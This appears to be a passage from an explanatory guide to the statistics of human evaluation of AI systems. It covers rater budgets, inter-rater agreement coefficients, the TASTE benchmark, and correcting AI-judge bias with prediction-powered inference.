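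In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) extended the simulations to categorical labels. They compared budgets from 100 to 50,000 labels on several datasets. DICES contains 350 chatbot conversations rated for safety, D3code contains 4,554 texts rated for offensiveness by people in 21 countries, and Jobs contains 2,000 tweets about work. The table gives the smallest budget that produced a significant result, with the best number of raters per item in brackets. "Majority label" is how often a model matched the raters' most common label. "Full distribution" is how closely the model's mix of labels matched the raters' mix.

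| Dataset | Majority label | Full distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity (2 labels) | 2,500 (1 rater) | 1,000 (120 raters) |
| DICES (3 labels) | 1,000 (1) | 500 (80) |
| D3code (2 labels) | 2,500 (2) | 1,000 (140) |
| Jobs, question 1 (5 labels) | 250 (1) | 250 (40) |
| Jobs, question 3 (12 labels) | 500 (100) | 250 (240) |

In *Building better AI benchmarks*, their summary of the work for Google, Korn and Welty (2026) write that the usual 1, 3 or 5 raters per item are often too few and that reliable results often need more than 10. This applies when measuring the full distribution of opinion. For the majority label, one or two raters per item were best in four of the five rows, because the money for each extra rater could have bought another item. The exception had 12 possible labels, where one person's choice is a poor guide to the most common one. In simulated datasets with unequal label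 frequencies, the best number of raters for the majority label also rose with the number of labels, from 1 with two labels to 10 with five and 80 with 12.

The large numbers of raters in the last column deserve caution. A budget of 1,000 labels with 120 raters per comment covers only about eight comments, and 250 labels with 240 raters covers a single tweet. Eight items, or even one, can be enough in the simulation because the errors added to model B are random and can appear on any item. A real system may do well on most requests and badly on medical ones, and a sample of eight could easily include no medical requests. The paper acknowledges that it tried only one type of error and did not check its recommendations on newly collected data.

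The best design also depends on whether researchers want a small p-value or a narrow confidence interval. For the full distribution, confidence intervals were narrowest with 5 to 8 raters per item on four of the five datasets, and with one rater per item on the other. A researcher who wants to estimate the size of a difference would therefore choose far fewer raters per item than the numbers in the table.

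The best design depends on the study's goal. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues) studies how to assign machine translations to raters so that a repeated evaluation ranks the systems in the same order. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cites Dorner and Hardt's result that, under certain assumptions about comparisons between two models, a large enough budget is better spent on labelling new items than on relabelling old ones.

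### Following each rater across items

Both sets of simulations left out the rater effect and treated the labels on each item as independent of those on every other item. Homan and colleagues note that this is reasonable only if each person in a large pool judges at most one item. In most studies people judge many items, so the budgets above are probably too low.

Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) removed this assumption in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* by resampling real labels from datasets that record who gave each one. In DICES, all 123 raters judged all 350 conversations, so the researchers could resample raters and conversations separately, as in Owen's method. In the toxicity data, the same small group of raters judged all 20 comments in a batch, so the researchers resampled whole batches, then comments and raters within each batch.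 They compared both methods with one that draws new raters for every item and so ignores which rater gave each label.

The table shows the smallest budgets that gave a significant result when a fifth of model B's labels had random errors.

| Dataset and measure | Ignoring who the raters are | Following raters or batches |
|---|---|---|
| DICES, majority label | 25,000 | not reached at 50,000 |
| DICES, mean absolute error | 1,000 | 2,500 |
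| Toxicity, majority label | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Toxicity, mean absolute error | 1,000 | 2,500 |

The ratios are approximate because the researchers tried only nine budgets, with large steps between them, and had to draw the same raters repeatedly to simulate the larger studies. But the direction agrees with the variance formula, and the necessary number of raters also rose. When model B had errors in 30% of its labels, the best number of raters for mean absolute error on DICES rose from 40 per item to 100.

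The comparison can also help with planning. The lower budgets, which assume new raters for every item, are realistic for a study that spreads its work over many people. The higher budgets apply when one panel judges everything.

### Scientists judging AI reviewers

The data in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) have several layers of dependence. Forty-five scientists judged 2,960 criticisms from human and AI peer reviews of 82 papers published in *Nature* or its sister journals. A criticism was "fully positive" if a scientist judged it correct, significant and well supported.

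The criticisms are nested within reviews, and the reviews within papers. For 55 of the papers, a single scientist judged every criticism. A harsh scientist or an unusually weak manuscript therefore affects a whole group of judgements. To account for this, Kim and colleagues calculated a rate for each paper, averaged the rates across papers, and resampled whole papers to obtain intervals.

The scientists made 442 judgements for the AI reviewer built on GPT-5.2. Treating these as independent gives an interval of 54% to 63% for the share that were fully positive. The interval based on papers is 52% to 67%, about as wide as 160 independent judgements would give. For the human reviewer whom the scientists rated best on each paper, the interval based on papers used 1,139 judgements but was about as wide as 260 independent ones would give. These conversions are rough because the two methods also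 weight papers differently.

How judgements are weighted can change the estimate. Human reviews contained between 1 and 72 criticisms, so a simple percentage mostly reflects the long ones. For the lowest-rated human reviewers, 29% of judgements were fully positive when every judgement counted equally, but the figure was 36% when every paper counted equally.

GPT-5.2 averaged 60%, compared with 48% for the top-rated human reviewers. In the paired comparison, it led by 11.6 percentage points, with an interval from 3.0 to 20.3. This supports a real advantage on the combined measure, but the interval is too wide to estimate the size of that advantage precisely.

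Kim and colleagues also fitted a mixed-effects logistic model to the individual judgements, with a random effect for each paper. Differences between papers accounted for 25% to 29% of the variance on the log-odds scale. The mixed model supported the same conclusions as the comparison of papers, some with much smaller p-values. For example, the p-value for GPT-5.2's criticisms being correct less often than those of the top-rated humans fell from 0.046 to below 0.001.

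The paper attributes this to the model's greater statistical power, but part of the gain is probably false precision. A random effect for each reviewed paper accounts for cases where the paper, or the scientist who judged it, makes all reviewers look worse. It doesn't account for a reviewer who does well on one paper and badly on another, so it treats the criticisms within a review as independent after adjusting for the paper's general level. If GPT-5.2 misunderstands a paper's method, several of its criticisms may be wrong for the same reason. The comparison of papers avoids this problem, so 0.046 is the safer figure.

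Neither analysis includes an effect for the scientist. The 45 scientists produced 109 sets of judgements, an average of 2.4 each, so some scientists judged more than one of the 82 papers. Resampling scientists as well would probably give somewhat wider intervals. This would be hard to do well with these data, because when only one scientist judged a paper, low ratings could reflect either a strict judge or poor reviews.

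## Agreement between raters

When two or more people judge the same items, researchers can measure inter-rater agreement. They usually report it as a single coefficient, and the choice of coefficient can greatly change how strong the agreement appears.

### Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa

Percent agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same answer:

Pₒ = items with the same answer / all items

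This is easy to understand, but it includes matches that happen by luck. Two people who answered yes-or-no questions by tossing coins would agree on about half of them. Cohen's kappa, which suits two raters who sort items into categories, corrects for this:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance if each rater said yes as often as they actually did but ignored the items. For yes-or-no answers, it is the product of the two raters' yes rates plus the product of their no rates. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance agreement and negative for agreement below chance.

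Suppose two people judge 20 answers from system A, and another two judge 20 answers from system B. Each pair agrees on 16 of its 20 answers.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Both say yes | 8 | 16 |
| Both say no | 8 | 0 |
| Only the first rater says yes | 2 | 2 |
| Only the second rater says yes | 2 | 2 |
| Percent agreement | 80% | 80% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 82% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.60 | −0.11 |
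| Gwet's AC1 | 0.60 | 0.76 |

For system A, each rater says yes half the time, so the agreement expected by chance, Pₑ, is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.60. For system B, each rater says yes 90% of the time, so Pₑ is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) ≈ −0.11.

Kappa is low for system B because almost every answer got a yes, so the raters would be expected to agree often by chance. Each rater rejected two answers, with no overlap, so the ratings give no evidence that both raters can recognize a bad answer. They don't show that the raters can't, either, because system B may have produced very few bad answers. The result is also fragile, since kappa would have been 0.32 if one rater had also rejected one of the answers the other rejected. Because kappa depends on the mix of items as well as on the raters, two studies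 with different mixes can't be compared by kappa alone.

The number of possible answers matters too. When Mei and colleagues checked their coders on five papers, the 81% agreement on yes-or-no questions corresponded to a kappa of 0.51. On questions with a single answer from a longer list, agreement was only 69% but kappa was 0.52, because people are less likely to match by luck when they have more options. (A sample methods paragraph later in the same paper gives somewhat different figures.)

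### Gwet's AC1

The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed a coefficient called AC1 to deal with cases like system B. It uses the same formula as kappa but estimates chance agreement on yes-or-no questions as:

Pₑ = 2π(1 − π)

Here π is the average share of yes answers. Gwet's Pₑ is 50% when yes and no are equally common and shrinks as one answer becomes dominant. Gwet reasons that raters agree by chance only on items hard enough to make them guess, and that a lopsided result suggests they rarely guessed. For system B, Pₑ falls to 18% and AC1 is 0.76.

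AC1 can be high even when raters ignore the items. Two raters who each approved 90% of answers at random would agree 82% of the time on average, which gives an AC1 of 0.78 and a kappa of zero. AC1 is more stable than kappa when most ratings fall in one category, but a high value doesn't show that raters can tell good answers from bad ones.

Researchers can avoid much of this dispute by publishing the four counts, or by reporting agreement on yes and on no separately. For System B, the other rater agreed with 32 of the 36 yes votes (89%) and none of the four no votes. Separate figures make this problem visible to readers who need the raters to catch bad answers.

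### More raters and numerical scores

Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, advise against using percent agreement alone. They recommend Cohen's kappa for two raters, Fleiss' kappa for several raters who all rate every item, and Krippendorff's alpha when some raters miss some items.

Fleiss' kappa compares every pair of votes on each item and calculates chance agreement from the overall share of each type of vote. For the adviser, 54.5% of the pairs match. With 65% of all votes favourable, chance agreement is 0.65² + 0.35², which is also 54.5%, so Fleiss' kappa is about 0.001. The 12 raters agreed no better than chance on which answers were good. Answers received 9, 6 or 5 favourable votes, which is about as much variation as there would be if all 20 were equally good, so the votes are no evidence that the 13 answers with a majority are better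 than the other seven. The overall approval rate of 65% can still be a fair estimate, because raters don't have to agree about particular answers for the average to be accurate.

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It can handle missing ratings and any number of raters, and it can weight disagreements by size, so that a 1 and a 5 count as further apart than a 4 and a 5. On yes-or-no answers, it is as sensitive as kappa to how common each answer is, and for system B it is −0.08.

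The intraclass correlation suits numerical scores. It is the share of the variance in the scores that comes from differences between items, rather than from differences between raters or residual variation. In the earlier example of language learners' responses, 62% of the variance was between responses, 10% between raters and 28% residual, so the intraclass correlation for one rater is 0.62. If researchers only want to rank the responses, and the same people score all of them, a rater's general strictness does not affect the ranking, so they can leave out the rater variance and get 0.62/0.90, or 0.69. The average score of three raters is more reliable than a single score, with an intraclass correlation of 0.83 when the rater variance is included. If a paper reports "ICC = 0.83" without naming the version, readers cannot tell how reliable one rater's scores are.

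### Uncertainty and verbal labels

Many papers describe a kappa above 0.6 as "substantial" and one above 0.8 as "almost perfect". These labels come from a 1977 paper by the statisticians Landis and Koch, who also called 0 to 0.20 "slight", 0.21 to 0.40 "fair" and 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate". They described the divisions as arbitrary. The labels don't depend on how common each answer is or what the ratings are for. A "substantial" kappa may be good enough for a study of writing style but not for deciding which medical answers are dangerous.

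A small study often can't establish which label applies to its kappa. When yes and no are equally common, kappa is roughly twice the proportion of agreement, minus one, so a Wilson interval for the agreement gives an approximate interval for kappa. The table assumes 80% agreement, which corresponds to a kappa of 0.60.

| Items | 95% interval for kappa | Labels within the interval |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.17 to 0.84 | slight to almost perfect |
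| 50 | 0.34 to 0.78 | fair to substantial |
| 190 | 0.47 to 0.70 | moderate to substantial |

In the survey by Mei and colleagues, the papers that reported agreement calculated it on a median of 190 items. Many researchers calculate agreement on a small subset and then have one person rate each remaining item. A kappa of 0.60 on a subset of 20 items is weak support for relying on a single rater, or for replacing a rater with an AI judge. The confidence interval for that kappa also covers only the sampling of items, and another two raters might agree much more or much less.

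### Agreement without accuracy

Agreement is evidence that a measurement is reliable, meaning consistent, but not that it is valid. Two general readers may both approve a fluent answer that recommends the wrong dose of a drug, and if they make the same mistakes throughout, their kappa will be 1.

Detailed instructions can increase agreement between raters but make the ratings less valid. Kraus and Kroll recount how researchers at UCLA sorted television programmes by how violent they were and worked hard to get their raters to agree. The raters did agree, but the scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as *Walker, Texas Ranger*, an action series about crime. The raters had presumably applied the written definition of violence correctly, but it wasn't what most people mean by the word.

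Raters can also disagree without anyone being wrong. If they are judging whether a poem is moving, a kappa of 0.2 may reflect real differences in how readers respond to it.

### Faulty instructions or real differences

Researchers disagree about what to do when agreement is low. In one tradition, they treat disagreement as noise that hides a correct label. They use agreement scores to find disputed items, then take a majority vote, have the raters discuss each case, or set the item aside as too hard. On this view, low agreement means the instructions were unclear or the raters careless, and researchers should improve both until the score rises.

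Other researchers treat disagreement as information about people. Amidei, Piwek and Willis argued in 2018, based on experiments with automatically generated questions, that people interpret language differently in ways that no instructions can remove. They warned that pushing for high agreement could reward systems for producing less natural language. In a 2024 paper on capturing differences between raters, Fleisig and colleagues ask for fuller reporting of disagreements. Mei and colleagues cite them for the point that a single agreement coefficient can't distinguish real differences of opinion from the effects of badly designed questions.

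Kraus and Kroll argue that the right way to treat disagreement depends on the task. Counting how often a name appears in a document has one correct answer, so any disagreement is an error. Classifying images has clear rules but some ambiguous cases. Deciding whether a remark is sexist draws on a person's experience and beliefs, so researchers should expect opinions to differ and record the differences. Some of this disagreement will still come from tiredness or misreading, so researchers should not treat every vote as a considered opinion.

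Agreement can also vary between items in the same task, however subjective the task is. Kraus and Kroll imagine people deciding whether sentences are evaluative religious speech. They expect people to agree that "Easter is a Christian holiday" doesn't qualify and that a claim about which religions are the most peaceful does. People would probably disagree about a less clear-cut sentence, which expresses pity for some suffering men and ends with "Bless them!" Kraus and Kroll predict that answers for that sentence would vary with where people live and who they are.

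Researchers can test which explanation applies to their own data. A first step is to have the same people rate the same items again after a week or two. If two raters hold the same views and differ only through random slips, each should match their own earlier answers about as often as they match each other. Suppose that they agree with each other on 80% of items, but each repeats 95% of their own answers. Slips then explain only about a quarter of the disagreement, and the rest is a stable difference between the two people. (If they remember their earlier answers, this test will overstate the stable part.)

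A stable difference between raters may still come from the instructions, because a rater who misread them once will probably misread them again. The second step is to ask the raters for their reasons, clarify any instructions they understood differently, and give the revised version to new raters. If one rater took "helpful" to mean "does what the user asked" and the other took it to mean "leaves the user better off", the question was ambiguous, and agreement should rise once the researchers choose a meaning. If both understood the question and one prefers blunt advice, agreement will stay low, and the researchers should report the split. They should also check that the clearer question still matches their claim, since the UCLA scheme would have passed a test based on agreement alone.

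Agreement can also depend on the form of the question. Celikyilmaz, Clark and Gao (2020) note in *Evaluation of Text Generation* that scores given to one text at a time can be inconsistent, and that in some cases raters agree more when they compare texts directly. Dropping the ratings that disagree would also raise every agreement coefficient, but it would not make the raters more reliable.

### Human agreement as a benchmark: TASTE

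Low agreement between people also makes it harder to measure how well an AI system judges. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether AI models can pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Nobody had carried out the proposals, so the "correct" choice is the one an experienced researcher preferred, and a model's accuracy is how often it agrees with such researchers.

Baig and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write proposals in response to 45 questions about safety research. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four assigned to each question. They worked alone first, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept two proposals as a test pair only if one researcher felt strongly confident about both after the discussion and scored them at least two points apart.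 That researcher's preference became the label. A limit on how often a proposal could appear left 92 pairs, drawn from 50 proposals.

To check the labels, Baig and colleagues compared them with the scores of researchers who had not taken part in the same discussion, because discussion can make people agree without making their judgments more reliable. The researchers' initial preferences matched only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. After the discussions, strongly confident preferences matched 68% of the time.

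Most of that increase probably came from selecting clear cases. Across all levels of confidence, agreement was 53% before discussion and 49% after. Among strongly confident preferences, it rose from 59% to 68%, but these figures come from 76 and 65 comparisons, too few to show that discussion helped. Requiring a gap of two points made a larger difference, raising agreement from 64% to 79% for proposals that answered different questions.

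Transcripts of the discussions support both the view that disagreement comes from avoidable mistakes and the view that it reflects real differences in judgement. In 17% of disagreements a researcher had misread the proposal, in 6% both researchers found it confusing, and in 5% it was unclear how well the proposal answered the question. Better writing or instructions could fix most of these. In another 9%, one researcher didn't know about relevant earlier work. But 23% came from different expectations about facts, such as whether a technique would generalise, and 21% from different views on how to weigh importance, novelty and feasibility. Clearer instructions would not remove these last two kinds of disagreement. The percentages are approximate because a language model sorted the transcripts into categories.

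### What 77% means

Baig and colleagues estimate that human experts agree with the final labels 77% of the time. For each proposal, they randomly picked the score of one of the two researchers who hadn't discussed it with the person who assigned the label. They treated the proposal with the higher score as the human choice and excluded ties, leaving 85 of the 92 pairs. A more common method, which uses only pairs where another researcher scored both proposals, gives 83% but covers only 50 pairs. Since guessing would produce 50% agreement, 77% corresponds to a kappa of about 0.54.

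The figure limits what a model can achieve. A model that judged exactly as well as a typical expert would score about 77%, not 100%, because the labels are themselves the opinions of single experts. A better judge could score more. Suppose that every expert independently picks the better proposal with probability q. Two experts then agree with probability:

q² + (1 − q)²

This is 77% when q is about 87%. A judge who was always right would match only 87% of the labels, because the other 13% would be wrong. The best possible score is also 87% if there is no right answer and 87% of experts prefer the same proposal in each pair, because the best strategy is then to name the majority's favourite every time.

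More careful judgements might raise these limits. A LessWrong commenter on the *TASTE* announcement calculated that researchers had about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and objected that neither the researchers nor the models had the resources to form a considered opinion. With more time, the researchers might have misread fewer proposals, though they would probably still have disagreed about what matters most.

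### What 92 pairs can show

Of the 19 models tested in August 2026, Claude Fable 5 scored highest, at 60%. Treating the 92 pairs as independent gives 95% intervals of about 50% to 69% for that score, about 67% to 85% for the human figure, and roughly 4 to 30 points for the 17-point difference between them. This suggests that experts predicted one another's preferences better than the model did. But the true intervals are wider, because the pairs are not independent and some proposals appear in up to ten of them.

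The evidence that Fable 5 does better than chance is weaker. If 19 models had guessed independently, the best of them would have scored about 60% on average. But Fable 5's accuracy rose when it did more reasoning, from 48% to 60% in one version and from 46% to 58% in another where it scored one proposal at a time. This makes pure luck less likely, although both versions use the same 92 pairs.

The lowest score among the 19 models was about 41%, which is also compatible with guessing. A model that guessed would get between 37 and 55 of the 92 pairs (40% to 60%) right about 95% of the time. A score of 45% would therefore be no evidence that a model judges worse than a coin toss or worse than Fable 5. Testing more models on the same pairs doesn't narrow these intervals; that would require more proposals and more researchers.

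A score well below 40% would also be informative, because a model has to recognise something about the proposals to disagree with experts so consistently. Fable 5 may have disagreed this consistently on part of the test. It got 69% right on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, so its overall score of 60% implies that it got only about 4 right out of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. Baig and colleagues found that models gave too much weight to how closely a proposal answered its question, which the instructions had told raters not to focus on. When they removed the question, the models improved by 17 percentage points on these 18 pairs, which fits this explanation but amounts to only about three pairs.

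Researchers can avoid the limit set by human agreement by using an outcome that doesn't depend on opinion. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), models design a series of experiments on a fixed problem, another AI system carries them out, and the score depends on how much computing it takes to reach a given result. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human expert on each task (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). This doesn't conflict with the TASTE result, because TasteVal covers the design and interpretation of experiments, while TASTE covers the choice of what to study. A model could be better than people at the first and still be poor at the second.

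## Using an AI judge to stretch a few human ratings

Human ratings are slow and expensive, so researchers often collect a few and have an AI judge score everything else. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), an early study of the method, gives cost as a main reason for using it. An AI judge can pick the better of two answers or score a single answer.

Usually, people rate a small sample of items, the judge scores all of them, and the researchers report how well the judge's scores agree with the human ratings. If the agreement looks high enough, they run their statistical tests on the judge's scores as if people had given them. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, points out that the human ratings then play no part in the result. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) reports that most evaluations either treat the judge's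 output as the truth or rely on informal fixes, such as combining the scores from several prompts.

### How a small bias becomes a significant result

A judge's random errors cancel out over many items, but its systematic errors, or biases, do not. If a judge overrates two systems equally, the comparison between them is still fair. But if it overrates long answers and one system writes longer ones, it will favour that system however many answers it scores.

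Suppose people would endorse 65% of the answers from each of two advisers, while an AI judge endorses 65% from one and 68% from the other. A test at the 5% level should find a difference 5% of the time.

| Answers scored per adviser | Chance of a significant difference |
|---|---|
| 100 | 7% |
| 1,000 | 30% |
| 10,000 | 99% |

More answers give a more precise estimate of how the judge rates the advisers, and its ratings do differ between them. A bias of three percentage points would barely lower the judge's agreement with people, so the usual check of that agreement would miss it.

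Arawjo simulated judges with different amounts of bias and random error, then tested for differences between groups that were in fact equally good. With five-point ratings, most agreement measures had the most false positives when agreement between the judge and people was between 0.80 and 0.90, which many papers would call "almost perfect". False positives fell to the expected 5% only when agreement was above 0.99. With continuous scores, false positives kept rising as the correlation rose. With yes-or-no judgements, a higher Cohen's kappa did mean fewer false positives, but the rate could still be about 37% at a kappa of 0.81.

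Random error explains much of this pattern. A judge with a lot of random error agrees poorly with people, and its scores are so scattered that a small bias is hard to detect. With less random error, agreement rises and the same bias becomes statistically significant. On a five-point scale the risk eventually falls again, probably because a bias of less than half a point disappears when the judge rounds its scores. A noisy judge still isn't preferable, because the noise would also hide real differences.

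Arawjo also tried real AI judges, and uncorrected statistical tests gave false positives 57% to 97% of the time, depending on the test. This setup was deliberately harsh because a different AI model scored each group. Researchers normally use the same judge for every group, so these rates don't show how often published findings are wrong.

A more realistic demonstration used 860 essays on four topics by students learning English. Trained raters gave the topics nearly equal average scores, from 3.06 to 3.15 out of 5. A panel of six AI models scored the same essays and agreed fairly well with people on 30 essays per topic (weighted kappa 0.66). The panel's scores nevertheless differed significantly between topics (p = 0.0002). It overrated essays about being busy by 0.15 points and underrated those about distance learning by 0.06. Arawjo chose these topics because their true scores were close,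 so the example shows that the problem can occur with real judges, but not how common it is.

A judge's bias can also hide a real improvement. In another of Arawjo's examples, which used simulated data, a new prompt made a chatbot's feedback 1.5 points better on a 25-point scale but also shorter. The judge scored long answers higher, so its ratings showed no difference, although its agreement with people was 0.83.

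### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the human ratings to estimate and remove the judge's bias. Suppose the adviser has answered 1,000 requests and a reviewer rates 25 of the answers, picked at random.

1. **Average the judge's scores on all the items.** The judge endorses 72% of the 1,000 answers.
2. **Estimate the judge's error on the human-rated items.** Of the 25 answers, the judge endorses 17 (68%) and the reviewer 15 (60%), so the judge appears to be 8 points too generous.
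3. **Subtract the error.** The corrected estimate is 72% − 8%, or 64%.
4. **Carry both uncertainties forward.** The judge's average has a standard error of 1.4 points. If the judge and the reviewer disagreed on four of the 25 answers, the estimated error has a standard error of 8 points. The combined figure is √(1.4² + 8²), or 8.1 points, which gives a 95% interval of about 48% to 80%.

The reviewer's 25 ratings alone would give 60%, with an interval of about 40% to 80%. The judge's scores alone would give 72%, with a far too narrow interval of 69% to 75%. Researchers who subtracted 8 points from every score and then analysed all 1,000 as usual would get an equally narrow interval, even though they estimated the 8 points from only 25 answers.

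If the judge is poor, the correction can add more noise than it removes. A refinement called PPI++ therefore gives the judge a weight, λ:

estimate = human average + λ × (judge's average on all items − judge's average on human-rated items)

A weight of 1 gives the 64% above, and a weight of 0 leaves the human average of 60%. The software chooses the weight, λ, from the data and sets it higher when the judge's scores follow the human ratings closely. In *No Free Lunch*, Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) note that survey statisticians already had equivalent methods for combining a few expensive measurements with many cheap ones.

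For yes-or-no judgements, researchers can also estimate the human endorsement rate, p, from the judge's error rates, as *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* does. If the judge endorses a share t of the answers people would endorse and a share f of those they would reject, its overall endorsement rate is q = t × p + f × (1 − p), so p = (q − f)/(t − f). Suppose the judge endorsed 14 of the 15 answers the reviewer liked and 3 of the 10 the reviewer disliked. With q = 0.72, the estimate is (0.72 − 0.30)/(0.93 − 0.30), or about 66%, close to the 64% from the other method.

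### What the judge's scores are worth

If n is the number of human-rated items, N the total number of items, and r the correlation between judge and human scores, the judge multiplies the value of the human ratings by:

1/(1 − r²(1 − n/N))

With r² = 0.4, n = 25 and N = 1,000, the multiplier is 1/(1 − 0.4 × 0.975), or 1.64, so the 25 ratings are equivalent to about 41. In Arawjo's simulations with 1,000 items and r² = 0.4, the average multiplier was slightly smaller, at 1.57, and the low end was 1.36. Those multipliers would make 25 ratings equivalent to about 39 and 34.

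The table shows the theoretical value of 25 human ratings.

| r² | 100 items in total | 1,000 items | Unlimited items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 29 | 31 | 31 |
| 0.4 | 36 | 41 | 42 |
| 0.6 | 45 | 60 | 63 |
| 0.8 | 63 | 114 | 125 |

Beyond about 1,000 items, more machine scores add little unless the judge is very good. Arawjo suggests aiming for an r² of at least 0.4 and ignoring the judge if r² is below 0.2, where some simulated gains were only 6%.

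Many real judges fall short of this. Arawjo collected five sets of paired human and AI scores. The r² was 0.67 for star ratings of app reviews and 0.53 for a set of privacy ratings, but only 0.06 for people's choices between chatbot answers, 0.05 for translation quality and 0.01 for decisions on conference papers. Some of the judges were small, cheap models, and a better model might do well on the same tasks. Noisy human ratings also limit the correlation, and the privacy ratings were averages over at least 50 people, which helps explain their higher r². Still, with an r² of 0.06, adding the judge's scores to 25 human ratings would give only the precision of fewer than 27 human ratings.

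If two systems answer the same requests, researchers also need to calculate r from the difference between the two answers' scores, correlating the judge's differences with people's. The judge's scores for single answers can correlate highly with people's because both are lower on hard requests, even if the judge is bad at telling which system handled a request better.

The multiplier increases the effective number of items rated, but not the number of people rating them. If one reviewer rated the 25 answers, the correction estimates what that reviewer would have said about all 1,000, and the "41 ratings" are all by the same person. In the adviser study, an AI judge could help the researchers generalise beyond the 20 answers but not beyond the 12 raters. Arawjo and Kim both leave formal methods for several raters to future work.

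### Random selection and enough human ratings

Prediction-powered inference works only if the human-rated items are a random sample of all the items. If the reviewer rates only short answers and the judge overrates long ones, the correction will miss the bias. When Arawjo simulated reviewers who picked items non-randomly, the worst false-positive rate was 18% for a corrected Wilcoxon test and 59% for a corrected Friedman test, which compares several systems by ranks.

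Researchers must also measure the judge's error on human-rated items that they did not use to improve it. If they adjust its instructions after seeing where it disagreed with the reviewer on a set of items, its error on that set will understate its error on other items.

If the judge matches the reviewer on all 25 answers, the method estimates an error of exactly zero with no uncertainty, even though that result is compatible with disagreement on 11% of all answers. Arawjo suggests adding two imaginary items to each system's human-rated ones, one with a small positive error and one with a small negative error, and disclosing the addition.

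The method can also fail when there are very few human ratings. The inventors of PPI++ wrote that it would always improve on human ratings alone, because a bad judge would get a weight near zero. Mani and colleagues show that this is guaranteed only for large samples. With few ratings, the estimate of λ is itself unreliable and can make the result worse. For normally distributed scores and an unlimited number of judged items, PPI++ helps only if the correlation exceeds:

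1/√(n − 2)

The threshold is 0.21 for 25 human ratings and 0.32 for 12. A judge that only just exceeds it gives no benefit, so a useful one has to be well above it. PPI++ also tends to produce intervals that are too narrow, because it uses the same ratings to choose the weight and to estimate the uncertainty.

Mani and colleagues analyse one solution, which is to split the human ratings in half, choose the weight on one half, compute the estimate on the other, then swap the halves and average. With 12 ratings, this raises the required correlation to 0.50. Arawjo's evalstats package keeps all the ratings together. It pulls an uncertain weight toward 0 or 1, depending on how often the judge appears informative in random resamples of the ratings, and widens the interval to allow for the uncertainty in the weight. The package requires at least 15 human-rated items per system, and Arawjo recommends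 30.

With these safeguards, the corrected tests had false-positive rates of about 4% to 6% on both simulated and real data. In the essay example, the corrected p-value was 0.31 instead of 0.0002. Arawjo repeated that analysis 300 times, each with a new random selection of essays for human rating, and the corrected test found a significant difference in 5% of the repeats.

### How many human reviews to plan

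Kim published a formula in May 2026 for planning such a study. Researchers first calculate n*, the number of human ratings they would need without a judge. Kim's variance equation can then be solved for the number of human reviews:

n = N(1 − r²)/(N/n* − r²)

This is the multiplier formula rearranged. If a study would need 200 human ratings without a judge, r² is 0.7 and the judge scores 2,000 items, it needs 2,000 × 0.3/(10 − 0.7), or about 65 human ratings. With 400 judged items it would need about 93. Judging more items cannot reduce the requirement below n* × (1 − r²), which is 60 in this example.

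A judge may be better on some kinds of item than on others. Kim cites a study of empathic communication in which the weighted kappa between experts and AI judges ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 aspects. Researchers can review more of the items on which the judge is weak. Suppose a study needs the equivalent of 200 human ratings and has 500 items of a kind where r² is 0.8 and 500 where it is 0.3. Researchers would need to review 33 of the first kind and 61 of the second, a total of 94, compared with about 102 if they reviewed the same share of each. The saving is usually modest, and in Kim's comparisons it was at most 13%.

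The greatest risk is overestimating r². If the researchers plan for 0.7 and the true value is 0.5, their 65 reviews will give the precision of about 126 ratings instead of 200. A small pilot can easily be this far off. An r² of 0.7 from 25 items has a 95% interval of roughly 0.44 to 0.86, and planning for the lower end would take about 118 reviews. The formula also assumes the human ratings are correct, so it doesn't account for careless or inconsistent reviewers.

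### The alternative annotator test

Some researchers want to know whether a model can take the place of a human rater altogether. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test that compares the model with each rater in turn:

1. At least three people rate the same random sample of items.
2. The researchers set one rater aside. For each item, they check whether the model or that rater agrees better with the remaining raters. A tie counts as a success for both.
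3. They calculate each side's success rate and test whether the model's rate is higher than the person's rate minus an allowance, ε. The allowance reflects the lower cost of using a model.
4. They repeat this for every rater and correct the p-values for multiple tests.
5. If the model wins against at least half of the raters, they accept it as a replacement.

Suppose three people rate 100 items, and we compare the model with the first rater on how well each agrees with the other two. The model agrees better on 15 items, the first rater agrees better on 22, and they tie on 63. Ties count as successes for both, so the model's success rate is 78% and the rater's is 85%. The model wins this comparison with an allowance of 0.2 (p = 0.02), because the data rule out a disadvantage of 20 points, but loses with an allowance of 0.1 (p = 0.31). If the other two comparisons came out the same way, the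 model would pass with the larger allowance even though each person did better than the model.

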